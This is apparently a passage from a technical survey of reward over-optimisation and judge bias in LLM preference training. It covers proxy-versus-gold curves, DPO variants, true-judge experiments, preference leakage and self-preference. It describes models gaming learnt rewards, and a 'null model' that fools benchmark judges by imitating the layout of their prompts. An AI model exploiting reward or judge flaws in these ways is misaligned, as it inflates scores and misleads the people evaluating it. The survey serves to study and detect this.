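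As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score's gain over the starting model with one formula for each method, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. A larger $a$ means faster gains at the start, and a larger $b$ means the proxy's errors dominate sooner.

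Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. Choosing the best of about six responses gives a KL divergence of 1 and a gold gain of 0.75. Choosing from about 150 gives a divergence of 4 and the peak gain of 1.0. Choosing from 22,000 gives a divergence of 9 and a gain of only 0.75, although these responses have the highest proxy scores of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold score.

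Two kinds of error in the proxy explain the curve. The simpler is random noise. If the noise varies as much as real quality does, half of any rise in the proxy's score is real and half is luck. This makes the gains smaller than they look, but under the usual assumptions about noise it can't make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy misjudges unfamiliar responses. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

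Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same gold score, so it looks worse at equal KL. But PPO reached a higher peak gold score when the results were plotted against the proxy's score. The KL-matched plots recommended for comparing methods show which method gains more per unit of KL, but a method that uses more KL can still produce the better model. When the true judge is a reward model, a laboratory can measure each method's peak directly.

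Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak gold score depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in labels added a little less than the one before. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and one using $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ (57.1%) or $\sqrt{M}$ (80.3%) fit much worse.

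In a simplified model of the problem, Aouad and colleagues also prove that any method that learns only from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL budget $K$ can gain at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$, ignoring constants inside the logarithm. Using more KL than about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. A method that can consult the true judge during training isn't limited by the number of labels in this way, so it starts with an advantage. Their experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training it, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real training and with human preferences to future work.

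### DPO over-optimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a relative of DPO with a different loss), each with seven strengths of the KL penalty, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to the one in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) over-optimised almost at once. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation.

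Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. GPT-4 scored the summaries but didn't supply the training labels, so this was not a known-judge experiment, and some of the decline could come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a reason to expect the decline in win rate even with perfect labels. The DPO loss depends only on the recorded pairs, so a model can lower it by ordering those pairs better while shifting probability towards bad responses that appear in no pair, which reduces its win rate.

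A known judge makes it possible to test a remedy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarisation task, with a "golden" reward model that labelled the pairs and scored the results. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

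The weight is large when the current model is likely to write both responses and small when it has become less likely to write them. Without the cap $\epsilon$, a few pairs could dominate training. As the model drifts from the reference, most weights shrink towards zero, so training slows to a stop by itself.

With a weak KL penalty, DPO and most of the variants designed to prevent over-optimisation peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO held its win rate or kept improving through two passes, and it stayed much closer to the reference model.

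On benchmarks with other judges, IS-DPO's lead over DPO was small. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO scored 6.33 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 5.81, while another variant, χ-PO, scored 6.85. On MT-Bench, IS-DPO scored 5.44 and DPO scored 5.39. The experiment with the golden model supports the claim that IS-DPO prevents over-optimisation, which the benchmark scores alone could not do, but it doesn't show that users would notice the difference.

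### Training methods under NVIDIA's true judge

Sun and colleagues used a known judge to compare many training methods on larger models. They made their reference models by fine-tuning the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 100,000 responses written by NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. The true judge was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, and they also used its scores to select preference pairs for 120,000 other prompts. All the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

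The evaluation used 1,024 LMSYS prompts to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints, another 1,024 for testing, and the 805 AlpacaEval instructions to test whether gains carried over to a different source. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the true judge prefers the trained model's response to the reference model's, so 50% means no improvement. The AlpacaEval results aren't comparable with leaderboard scores because the leaderboard uses a different reference model and judge.

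Their own family of methods, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), trains a model to match the size of the judge's preferences as well as their order. The version called RPO-bwd takes several responses to a prompt and converts the judge's rewards into target shares, $q_k \propto e^{\eta r(x,y_k)}$, where $\eta$ sets the scale. It converts the model's log-ratios into shares in the same way, $p_k \propto \left(\pi(y_k \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)\right)^{\beta}$, and minimises

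$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If the two answers about bread have rewards of 2 and 1 and $\eta = 1$, the targets are 73% and 27%. DPO is the special case in which the winner's target is always 100%. A second version, RPO-sqloo, uses a squared distance instead and is identical to RLOO when trained on fresh responses.

The table gives win rates with the true judge. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. Each 8B score is the average of three runs, but each 70B score comes from one run.

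| Method | Responses | 8B, LMSYS test | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS test | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | Offline | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | Offline | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| RPO-bwd | Offline | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO-sqloo | Offline | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| RPO-bwd | Online | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
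| RLOO | Online | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |

Among the offline methods, DPO, SimPO and RPO-bwd perform similarly at 8B, and KTO and RPO-sqloo are clearly worse at both sizes. Training offline RPO on four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

Online training beat offline training whenever the loss was the same. But RLOO at 70B, which uses the true judge at every step, scored 3 points lower than offline DPO on the LMSYS prompts and 6 points lower on AlpacaEval. Several 70B runs with RLOO crashed partway through, while those with online RPO-bwd stayed stable. One likely reason is that RPO-bwd's update for each response depends on the difference between two shares, which always lies between −1 and 1, whereas RLOO uses the rewards directly.

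Online training's lead also shrank when Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure with new prompts, using each round's model as the next reference. At 70B, online RPO-bwd led its offline version by 85.7 to 75.9 after one round on the LMSYS test prompts. After three rounds, the online version scored 90.1 and the offline version 90.3. At 8B, three rounds of offline DPO reached 83.0, more than any single-round method in the table.

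Sun and colleagues first checked whether their design could detect a difference they expected to find. They trained the 8B model with DPO, once on pairs from the LMSYS prompts and once on pairs from synthetic prompts, and tracked both runs with the true judge and with MT-Bench, graded by Mistral Large 2. On the validation prompts, the true judge's average reward and win rate rose steadily and were higher for the run trained on LMSYS pairs. The MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a clear pattern, so Sun and colleagues distrusted them.

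This is good evidence that MT-Bench measures differences of this size poorly. The validation set has over ten times as many prompts as MT-Bench, which explains some of the contrast. Mistral Large 2 may also be less sensitive than Nemotron to whatever the training changed, and the experiment can't distinguish a noisy benchmark from a judge with different preferences. The true judge's scores also don't settle which training prompts are better. On the LMSYS test prompts, training on LMSYS prompts scored 70.5 against 67.3 for synthetic prompts, but on AlpacaEval the synthetic prompts led by 73.3 to 71.6, a difference within the margins of error.

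### Swapping the true judge for a learnt reward model

Developers who rely on human votes have no true judge to consult during training. To reproduce this situation, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference pairs, starting from the reference model, and ran both online methods with it. The true judge still scored the results. The experiment therefore covers every combination of the two methods and two reward models for each model size and set of prompts.

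| Model and prompts | RPO-bwd, true judge | RLOO, true judge | Lead | RPO-bwd, learnt | RLOO, learnt | Lead | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LMSYS test | 78.6 | 77.9 | +0.7 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 77.9 | 74.8 | +3.1 | 58.5 | 56.7 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| 70B, LMSYS test | 85.7 | 78.5 | +7.2 | 52.9 | 52.6 | +0.3 | +6.9 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval | 85.5 | 76.1 | +9.4 | 52.2 | 53.8 | −1.6 | +11.0 |

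Replacing the true judge with the learnt reward model lowers scores by 18 to 33 points, while changing the method moves them by at most 9.4. At 70B, online RPO-bwd has a large lead with the true judge but none with the learnt reward model, so tests with only the learnt model would have made the two methods look equally good.

The reversal on AlpacaEval is not evidence that RLOO is better with a learnt reward model. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.6-point gap. RPO-bwd has the higher average reward, at 5.695 against 5.685 for RLOO. Both are barely above the reference model's 5.671, so there is little improvement on which to compare the methods. The 7.2-point lead on the LMSYS prompts is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone. But it comes from one run per method, and RLOO's instability at this size might have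 lowered its result by several points that another run or a wider search would recover.

Whether online training beats offline training also depends on the reward model. At 8B on the LMSYS test prompts, online RPO-bwd scored 78.6 with the true judge and 57.3 with the learnt reward model, while offline DPO scored 70.5. At 70B, RPO-bwd scored 85.7 with the true judge and 52.9 with the learnt model, while DPO scored 81.7. DPO and the learnt reward model learnt from the same pairs, so comparing DPO with online training on the learnt model matches the situation of a developer who has only a fixed set of labels. In that comparison, DPO scored 13 points higher at 8B and 29 points higher at 70B.

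During training, the learnt model's reward kept rising as the true judge's reward fell, the pattern Gao and colleagues described. If anything, the published scores overstate how well training with the learnt model works, because Sun and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint using the true judge's scores on the validation prompts. A developer without access to the true judge might have kept a later and worse checkpoint.

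Still, 57.3 and 52.9 are results for only one way of building a reward model, simply training it on the pairs, which Sun and colleagues say is probably not enough. The pairs contained only the reference model's responses, so the reward model had no examples of what later versions would write. We also can't safely conclude that learnt reward models work worse for larger language models, because the 8B reward model learned from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, while the 70B one used a regression loss.

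Zhang and Ranganath ran a similar swap and got the opposite result. They trained a pairwise "oracle" on each of two preference datasets and used it both to relabel the data and to score the final models. They trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO, using as the reward either the oracle itself or a scalar reward model that was learnt from the oracle's labels and was 81% to 83% accurate. They compared the two rewards under the standard objective at four strengths of the KL penalty on each dataset. The learnt reward model gave the better result in all eight comparisons, by 6 to 28 points.

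This doesn't mean that a worse reward model is better, because the oracle's signal was noisier. The oracle compared each new response with a single random response from the starting model, whereas the scalar model scored each response separately. In another version of the objective, both reward models compared each response with a random one, and each model won four of the eight comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that PPO often failed to optimise the objective it was given. Across their settings, the training loss predicted the win rate, but the choice of reward model did not. A true judge helps only when the method optimises it successfully, as the two online methods did in the NVIDIA experiment.

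### The case for the design and its limits

Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary comparisons of methods are hard to interpret because the training data and the benchmark are only indirectly connected. A method can learn the preferences in a dataset perfectly and gain nothing on MT-Bench, and another can improve its score by accident. When the same judge provides the labels and the scores, a method that doesn't improve can only have failed to learn that judge's preferences. They add that any reasonable reward model can serve as the judge, since the experiment assumes that it is right.

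Zhang and Ranganath offer some theoretical support. They prove that an evaluation must be a form of win rate under the preferences behind the data if it respects those preferences and weights each response by how often the model writes it. MT-Bench grades from another judge are not such a win rate. The proof doesn't address whether the preferences are worth satisfying.

The main limitation of this design is that it measures how well a method optimises for the chosen judge, not how good the answers are. Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model leaves out one source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people really want. The omission matters most when the methods query the true judge directly. If Nemotron overrates confident answers, a method can score higher by producing more of them, even if the answers are no better. The online model that reached 93.8% on AlpacaEval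 after three rounds may be much better than the reference model, or it may have learned to produce answers that Nemotron overrates. Human votes or scores from an unrelated judge could show which is true, but Sun and colleagues report neither for that model.

The design also favours methods that can query the judge, because they get scores for the model's newest responses. Human labellers can't supply tens of thousands of such scores in the middle of a training run. The number of queries doesn't explain the advantage. An online run at 70B lasted at most 250 steps, with 64 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, so it needed at most 64,000 scores, while the offline pairs needed at least 240,000. Access to the size of the rewards doesn't explain it either, since offline RPO-bwd also uses this information and does no better than DPO at 70B. Sun and colleagues take this into account by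 recommending iterative online training to developers with a strong reward model or an automatic checker, and iterative offline training, with new labels in each round, to those who rely on human labellers.

Sun and colleagues' claim that any reasonable reward model can serve as the true judge is less convincing. In the experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues, changing the labelling model from ArmoRM to a Llama chat model reversed the order of DPO, SimPO and CPO. The ranking of methods under Nemotron might also change with a different true judge, but Sun and colleagues tried only one and left others to future work. Repeating the 8B part of the table with a reward model from a different laboratory would be an easy test, since it needs no new methods or prompts.

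The true judge is also more consistent than people. It gives the same response the same score every time, so the labels contain no random errors, and the experiment can't measure the benefit of a method designed to tolerate unreliable labels. Researchers can add noise by drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the response with the higher score. When Aouad and colleagues did this, 33.6% of the labels changed.

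Nguyen and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the choice of judge. They scored five methods on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using both a reward model and GPT-4. A version of DPO that penalises length came second under the reward model, with 83.9% against 84.6% for IS-DPO, but last under GPT-4, with 58.0%, 13 points behind ordinary DPO. If an experiment had used that reward model as the true judge, the length penalty would have looked like an improvement.

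## When the judge shares the training reward model's preferences

NVIDIA's researchers deliberately used one network as both the training reward model and the judge, to learn how well each method satisfies a fixed set of preferences. Most papers instead claim that their trained model gives better answers, and they support the claim with a judge's score. If the judge shares preferences with the training reward model, that score can rise even when the answers don't improve.

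### How agreement becomes a gain

Suppose training raises the reward model's average score by three points. One point comes from better answers, one from extra bullet points, which the judge also overrates, and one from exclamation marks, which only the reward model overrates. The judge's score goes up by two points. A judge with neither weakness would add one. In symbols, the change in a judge's score is

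$$\Delta_{\text{judge}} = \Delta q + \Delta s + \Delta u$$

where $\Delta q$ is the change in real quality, $\Delta s$ comes from features that the judge and the reward model both overrate, and $\Delta u$ comes from features that only the judge overrates. Training doesn't aim at $\Delta u$, so it should usually be small. Training does aim at $\Delta s$, and anyone who reads the judge's score as a measure of quality credits the model with it.

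The effect of a preference shared by the judge and the reward model can also be mistaken for an effect of the training method. If both favour bullet points, for example, a method that optimises harder will learn to use them sooner and score higher. Matching the prompts, queries and tuning does not remove this lead, because both methods learned from the same reward model and one optimised it further.

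A reward model and a judge can come to agree in several ways:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| One model fills both roles | GPT-4 Turbo labels the training pairs and then judges AlpacaEval 2 |
| The reward model learned from the judge's labels | A developer finds the judge too expensive to query during training, so trains a small reward model to imitate it |
| Both belong to one model family | One version of GPT-4 labels the pairs and a later version judges the results |
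| Both have the same taste by coincidence | Two unrelated models overrate long answers with headings |

A reader can often spot the first three links from the names in a paper's methods section. The last one leaves no such trace.

### Measuring preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the judge and the model that generated the training data are the same, when one descends from the other, and when they belong to the same family. The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The researchers collected answers to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each model's answers. The students were versions of Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B without earlier instruction training, so they hadn't already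 picked up another chatbot's style. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students against each other.

These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o met the one taught by Gemini:

| Student | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Taught by GPT-4o | 55.1% | 36.8% |
| Taught by Gemini | 44.9% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers its own student, so the choice of judge decides which student wins. To put one number on this, the researchers compare each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two judges:

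$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

Here $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that student $i$ gets from its own teacher, and $A_i$ is the average of its win rates from both judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% and gets 55.1% from its teacher, a relative increase of 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05% and gets 63.2% from its teacher, a relative increase of 16.9%. The leakage score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4%. When the students are about evenly matched and ties are impossible, the score is close to the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3.

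The table gives the leakage scores for every pair of teachers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
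| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The largest scores all involve Gemini. Three annotators compared responses to 100 of the AlpacaEval 2 questions, and their votes suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. That fits the table, though 100 questions is a small sample. The scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. A rewritten prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, whereas three repeat runs differed by about a point.

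A score near zero does not prove that leakage is absent, because the formula measures only disagreement between the two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama overrate the same features, both will inflate the same student's rating by the same amount, and the score will be zero.

### Descendants, siblings and preference labels

Li, Sun and colleagues tested how far leakage extends by varying the relationship between the teacher and the judge, using Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini.

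| Source of the training signal | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself writes the answers | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| The judge's student writes them, for the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| The judge's student writes them, for new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| A close sibling of the judge writes them | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| A more distant sibling writes them | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| The judge only labels pairs, and DPO trains on them | 7.7% | 2.7% |

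Leakage was almost as strong when a student taught by GPT-4o wrote the training answers for a new student, which GPT-4o then judged. A laboratory that trains on text from an open model may therefore produce a model favoured by a judge the laboratory has never used. The results are more reassuring when the judge is a sibling of the teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%.

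The DPO row matters most for preference optimisation. The researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on each teacher's choices between two responses to each prompt. Average leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, probably because a teacher passes on much less of its style by choosing between responses than by writing them.

Even so, 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 means the two judges differ by about 2.7 points. COPO led SELM by 0.9 to 2.6 points on the same benchmark, so leakage of this size could account for a small published gain. The DPO test covers one student and one pair of judges, the pair with the most leakage for Mistral in the main experiment, so other pairs may well show less. On the other hand, this DPO run learned from one fixed set of labels, and the experiment did not include online methods. Those methods query the reward model thousands of times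 as the student changes, which gives the student more chances to learn what the reward model overrates.

Students seem to inherit largely style from their teachers. When the researchers asked the judges to recognise their students' answers, they could not do so reliably, with accuracies of 30% to 53%. Yet a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right teacher for 82.4% of responses, compared with 33% for guessing among three. So researchers can't test whether a judge is biased towards a system by asking it.

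The researchers then had Qwen3 8B rewrite the responses to remove one surface feature at a time, keeping the meaning. Removing style cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%, while removing formatting cut it to 9.8% and removing wording to 11.2%. Between the Llama and Gemini judges, removing style or formatting lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Surface features therefore account for up to half of the leakage. The rest could come from content, or from traces of style that the rewriting missed. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming.

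Telling the judge to be impartial did not help. The researchers used human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred that response and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning against favouritism. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The only large reduction, to 7.3, came from a correction estimated from similar comparisons in a separate set.

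### Judges' preference for their own outputs

A simpler problem related to leakage is that a judge tends to prefer text it wrote itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported this for leading models of the time and linked it to their ability to recognise their own text. A discussion of the work offers an explanation that does not depend on recognition. To evaluate an answer, a judge must in effect answer the question itself and compare. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer to a subjective question, so the judge is more likely to approve of an answer from its copy.

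Later researchers found that self-preference is hard to measure. If GPT-4 prefers its own answers to a weaker model's, its answers may be better. The usual measure is the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and the scores it gives others'. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that this gap mixes bias with quality, and they use reference judgements to separate the two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a further confound and estimate that dealing with it could cut the measurement error by 89.6%. The 2024 estimates of self-preference may therefore be too high.

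Newer models still show a preference of this kind when human votes provide the reference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a test in which the team that runs Chatbot Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 that people had already voted on. Most judges favoured their own responses and those of sibling models. The judges also agreed with each other far more often than with the voters, and when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that gap is noise, since each comparison had a single voter, but a preference shared by the twelve judges would also produce a gap.

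*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures such preferences family by family in panels of judges. In Han and Kim's own test of five judges, three favoured their provider's systems, but one marked them down. A developer therefore can't assume that every judge overrates related models, or correct for this bias by subtracting a standard amount.

Disguising which model wrote a response only partly protects against a judge's preference for its own outputs. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they neutralised the stylistic differences more completely.

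### Length, style and constant answers

In 2024, the best-known shared taste was for length. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, introduced that year, was a response to it. For one system, its regression has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{system wins on } x) = \sigma\big(a + b\,h_x + c\,t_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the system's overall strength, $h_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction and $b$ is how much difficulty affects this system. In the last term, $t_x$ is the difference in length between the two responses, squeezed to lie between −1 and 1, and $c$ is how strongly the judge prefers longer responses. The corrected win rate is the average of $\sigma(a + b\,h_x)$, which leaves out the length term. If a system has $a = b = 0$, $c = 0.8$ and $t_x = 0.5$ on every instruction, its raw win rate is about 60% and its corrected one is 50%.

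The correction removes only what the length term captures. If the judge overrates headings or a confident tone in responses of equal length, the regression includes that bias in $a$. It also can't separate the judge's preference for length from the value of saying more, so it may give too little credit to a system that writes longer answers when it has more to explain, and too much to one that pads every answer. The leakage scores on AlpacaEval 2 further suggest that judges can still strongly prefer one style after a benchmark reduces the effect of length.

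A reward model and a judge can both favour longer responses. In decoding experiments with a LLaMA 7B model, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, found that longer responses earned higher rewards on average. Asked whether to lease or buy a car, the plain model answered in three short sentences and earned a reward of 4.5. With their method, which steers towards high reward, the answer ran to several long sentences and earned 8.7. The longer answer contains more advice, but a method that had learned only to write at length would also gain on both the reward model and a judge that favours length.

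Later in 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, reported a more extreme result. Its "null model" gives the same fixed response to every prompt. The response imitates the layout of the judge's instructions, which misleads the judge about what it is comparing. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

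This proves that bad answers can score high on these benchmarks, even after correcting for length. It doesn't show that ordinary preference optimisation finds such tricks, because the researchers searched for the response deliberately, and anyone who read it would notice. But training against the judge, or against a reward model that imitates it, also searches for whatever the judge rates more highly. A milder exploit, such as ending every answer with a confident summary, would be much harder to notice. The 2025 and 2026 studies on leakage and self-preference examine these subtler features rather than length, and none of the fixes they tested removed the problem entirely.

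### The cross-evaluation matrix

A laboratory can look for shared preferences directly with a cross-evaluation matrix. It trains one system with each of several reward models, using the same method, and then has every reward model score every system. The rows are the training reward models and the columns are the scorers. Reward models use different scales, so each cell should hold a quantity that doesn't depend on the scale, such as the share of prompts on which the scorer rates the trained system's response above the starting model's. The numbers in this table are invented, and 50% means no improvement.

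| Trained with | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **72%** | 51% | 50% |
| B | 61% | **70%** | 60% |
| C | 60% | 61% | **68%** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows how each system scores under the reward model that trained it. A's system has the highest diagonal score, but it shows no improvement under B or C, so its 22-point gain comes from something that only A rewards. The systems trained with B and C keep about 10 points of their gain under every other scorer. Those 10 points are the better estimate of real improvement, and the remaining 8 to 10 on the diagonal are probably specific to the reward model that trained the system. Averaged over the off-diagonal cells, A's system scores lowest, at 50.5% against 60.5% for the other two.

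To compare a new method with an old one, the laboratory builds a matrix for each and subtracts the old from the new. If the new method leads by 6 points on the diagonal, where the same reward model trains and scores, and by 1 point off it, most of its diagonal lead comes from following each reward model more closely, including its mistakes. Each row needs a training run, but adding a scorer as an extra column needs only another round of scoring.

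Researchers have run parts of this matrix with trained models. The win rates for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini form a complete two-by-two case, although the teachers supplied answers instead of rewards. The leakage experiment with DPO is a closer match because its teachers supplied preference labels. The experiment by Razin and colleagues with four public reward models covers the diagonal and one outside column, ArmoRM. The runs with RM-Gemma-2B resemble row A in the invented table.

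### Swapping the scorer at decoding time

Two papers cross-score systems that use a reward model at decoding time, while the language model generates text, and leave the language model's parameters unchanged. This takes less compute than training, but the reward model can still steer the language model toward bad outputs. In CARDS, the method from the 2024 paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, the language model generates a short segment, which ends when its uncertainty about the next word is high. A reward model then scores the text so far, and if the score is too low, the language model usually has to generate the segment again.

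The researchers used one reward model with LLaMA 7B and another with Mistral 7B, then scored each system with both reward models. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | LLaMA: own reward model | LLaMA: other reward model | LLaMA: GPT-4 | Mistral: own reward model | Mistral: other reward model | Mistral: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
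| PPO | 6.10 | 3.67 | 5.76 | 6.59 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| DPO | 6.01 | 1.82 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 6.05 | 7.25 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| RAIN | 7.56 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 7.64 | 5.27 | 7.30 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

With Mistral, CARDS raises the score from 5.05 to 12.49 when scored by the reward model that steers it, but only from 6.05 to 6.14 when scored by the other reward model. With LLaMA, CARDS keeps more of its gain under the other reward model but falls behind RAIN. In RAIN, the language model assesses its own partial answers instead of using a reward model, so the choice of scorer gave it no advantage.

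The comparison with PPO shows how a shared scorer can favour a method. The PPO models were public checkpoints, so they had no particular connection to the reward models in the table. With LLaMA, CARDS led PPO by 2.2 points when scored by the reward model that steered CARDS and by 0.2 when scored by the other. Li, Wang and colleagues put the cross-scores in an appendix, explaining that different reward models have slightly different preferences, but those differences are the reason to run the test.

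The second paper, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), modifies the reward before using it. Because of the KL penalty, a reward that accurately reflects preferences may be too weak to change a biased model. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta = 1$, using these values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

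The paper treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which the reward provider commits to a reward first and the language model then responds. The best bounded reward is a threshold that gives the maximum reward to every answer better than the steered model's eventual average and zero to every worse one. In practice, the paper uses a smooth version of this step.

To check that the gains weren't specific to one reward model, they steered with one and scored with another.

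| Steered by | Scored by | Original reward | Shaped reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 | +0.20 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 | +0.31 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 | +0.06 |

Shaping helped in all three cases, which is better evidence than the diagonal alone. The first row is the weakest test of independence because both reward models come from Skywork, though Wang and colleagues say the models' training data differ. The gain of 0.06 in the last row is small and has no error bar. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch in preferences. On ten responses to each of 300 prompts, UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of pairs and chose the same best response for 19.7% of prompts, compared with 31.0% and 35.7% for UltraRM and Skywork-Llama. Random choices would give 50% and 10%. Three results with different scales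 and decoding methods are not enough to test that explanation, but the disagreement rates show how demanding each swap was.

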